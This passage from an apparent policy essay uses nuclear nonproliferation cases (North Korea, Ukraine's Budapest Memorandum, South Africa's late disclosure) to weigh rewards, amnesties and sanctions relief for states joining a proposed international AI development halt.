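The United States supplied oil in exchange for a freeze on North Korea's plutonium program, and North Korea had kept that freeze. When Washington stopped the oil to punish uranium enrichment, North Korea lost its reason to maintain the freeze, even though its used fuel already held enough plutonium for several bombs. A separate penalty for enrichment might have saved the freeze, but it would have meant supplying oil to a government that had just been caught cheating, which few members of Congress would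 have defended.

### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, more than Britain, France and China had combined. Moscow kept the launch codes. The United States and Russia pressed Ukraine to give the weapons up, and in January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia in return for reactor fuel and American money for dismantling the missiles.

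Ukraine also wanted protection. Russia, Britain and the United States signed a memorandum in Budapest on December 5, 1994, in which they promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force against it and not to coerce it economically. They also promised to seek help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about the commitments. None of them promised to defend it. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

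Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and stayed away from the consultations that Ukraine called for. In 2022 it invaded the rest of Ukraine. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of Pauly's book, lists these attacks, the overthrow of Gaddafi and the American return to sanctions on Iran as cases in which powerful states publicly broke their assurances.

Ukraine's choice in 1994 was harder than people now tend to remember. To keep a usable arsenal, it would have needed to take control of the warheads from Moscow, maintain them, and survive as a poor new state with both nuclear superpowers against it. It received the fuel and the money within a few years, and nobody could take them back. But the promise to respect its borders had to be kept every year after that, and the memorandum set no penalty for breaking it. Russia could also veto any action by the Security Council.

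Other governments may simply see that Ukraine gave up nuclear weapons in return for written assurances and later lost territory. A state deciding whether to hand over its AI chips will probably want rewards it can keep even if the promises are broken.

### South Africa's late confession

South Africa built six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction in February 1990, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Arsenal and Missile Types*, and the country joined the nonproliferation treaty in July 1991. But it did not admit the weapons had existed until March 24, 1993.

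The delay was deliberate. Pauly found internal documents in which South African leaders planned how to hide the weapons work from the IAEA, and South African History Online reports that the government had hoped never to admit it. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, inspectors found about 400 kg of highly enriched uranium and immediately suspected a weapons program. The IAEA kept its findings confidential to encourage South Africa to disclose more, but hints leaked. By late 1992 the African National Congress, which expected to win the country's first election open to all races, was demanding a full account. After de Klerk's speech, inspectors worked from April to August 1993 and confirmed that South Africa had dismantled the program.

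South Africa's case is encouraging for an amnesty because the outside world did not punish the country for its confession. But the circumstances were unusually favorable, since the weapons were gone, apartheid was ending, and de Klerk's government was about to lose power. Pauly thinks the government disarmed mainly because it did not want a Black-majority government to inherit the bomb. Even with so little to fear, it confessed only after inspectors had found evidence and its opponents had begun asking questions. Iraq was similarly reluctant to admit what inspectors did not know. An offer of amnesty will therefore probably persuade a government to reveal only the secrets it expects others to discover.

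### What an AI agreement could offer

The MIRI draft offers reluctant states access to computing. Members could provide it by shipping them chips, or by letting them rent computing and use AI models in data centers elsewhere. A state could keep using shipped chips if relations soured, but it could also move them to a hidden cluster. Members could cut off rented computing the day after they found a violation, which would help deter cheating but also make the offer less reassuring. In late 2026 China left hundreds of thousands of American chips waiting in Hong Kong, apparently because it did not want to depend on the United States. A smaller country might worry less about dependence if it had several suppliers and held its own chips at a declared site, where inspectors could count them.

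A strict halt would limit the benefits members could share. If everyone stopped at the MIRI draft's cap, members would have no new frontier models to offer, though existing models and permitted computing could still be valuable to a country without either. An agreement that let monitored companies keep advancing could offer much more, so holdouts would lose more by staying outside.

Governments could also share safety tests, security advice and warnings about dangerous failures. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to create in September is a small step toward this. Safety help is easy to give, but it is a poor reward because members would be reluctant to withhold it from a country that broke the rules, where an unsafe project would endanger them too.

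An amnesty would suit the start of an agreement, when states are deciding whether to declare every chip they own. Members could promise not to punish any earlier project that a state reports within the 120 days the MIRI draft allows for registering clusters. South Africa's experience suggests keeping declarations confidential at first, and Libya's suggests telling a state privately what intelligence services have already found. The draft's rule treating any unauthorized development as a bid for superintelligence would discourage late confessions of small violations.

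An amnesty announced in advance could set off a rush, since a government might train a forbidden model quickly, declare it and keep it. Members could avoid this by forgiving the training but requiring the government to lock up the model or destroy it, though they could never be certain that the government had not kept a copy.

Another reform would set a fixed test for ending penalties. American sanctions are much easier to impose than to lift. According to *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the US Treasury added about twice as many names to its sanctions lists between 2009 and 2019 as it removed. Pauly suggests giving sanctions an expiry date, so that politicians do not have to vote for what looks like a gift to an enemy. Pauly also suggests creating a separate Treasury office to handle relief.

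Members of an AI accord could agree to resume chip sales to a violator 60 days after inspectors confirm that it has closed its undeclared site and accounted for its chips, unless a large majority votes to continue the ban. This would be the reverse of snapback in the 2015 Iran deal, which let a single participant restore sanctions. Here, no single hostile government could keep the ban in place after the violator had passed inspection. An expiry date without inspections would be worse, because a violator could wait for the ban to end without closing the site.

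### Paying for threats to race

Rewards can encourage the behavior they are supposed to end. If states that start large AI projects receive chips for stopping, other states have a reason to start their own. South Korea kept its American troops in the 1970s partly by showing that it might otherwise build a bomb. Pauly cites Tristan Volpe's work on this kind of bargaining, in which states get close enough to a nuclear weapon to win concessions, but not so close that others wouldn't believe a promise to stop.

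Members could reduce the problem by offering the same benefits to every state that accepts the limits, including those that never had a frontier project. The nonproliferation treaty similarly promises all its members help with civilian nuclear energy. This approach costs more, but states would gain nothing extra by starting a project. Paying each state according to the size of the project it gives up would be a mistake, because AI companies would have a reason to expand before the limits took effect, as Chinese chemical producers did before the Kigali limits.

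A uniform offer may still be too small for the states that matter most. China and the United States would give up projects worth far more to them than rented computing. Each mainly wants the other to stop, and an agreement can provide that only if verification works.

### Promises that have to outlast governments

American promises on nuclear programs have often depended on who was president. The oil shipments to North Korea ended less than two years after President Bill Clinton left office, and the sanctions relief for Iran ended 16 months after President Barack Obama did. A 20-year halt would have to last through five American presidential elections. China has no such elections, but its policies can change without notice, and outsiders see less of the debate beforehand.

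Washington could involve Congress early, as Miller suggested, and follow Pauly's advice to leave presidents the power to waive sanctions. But that power would let one president lift sanctions and the next restore them. A treaty approved by the Senate would be more binding, though it needs a two-thirds vote and a president can still withdraw from it.

Relying less on promises may be safer. Members could deliver part of the reward at the start, in goods the recipient can keep, and give each state a legal remedy beyond ceasing to comply if the others broke their word. If several countries supplied the chips and computing, a change of government in one of them would do less damage. Europe's failure to preserve its trade with Iran after 2018 suggests that this protection has limits.

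AI adds a problem that nuclear negotiators did not face to the same degree. If one member kept advancing under the agreement while the others held back, its promise to share the benefits would become less believable as its lead grew, for the reason Cebul and colleagues give. Once its lead was decisive, the others could not force it to share. States that expect this will want the leader to accept limits too, or to hand over much of what it has promised while they can still respond if it refuses.
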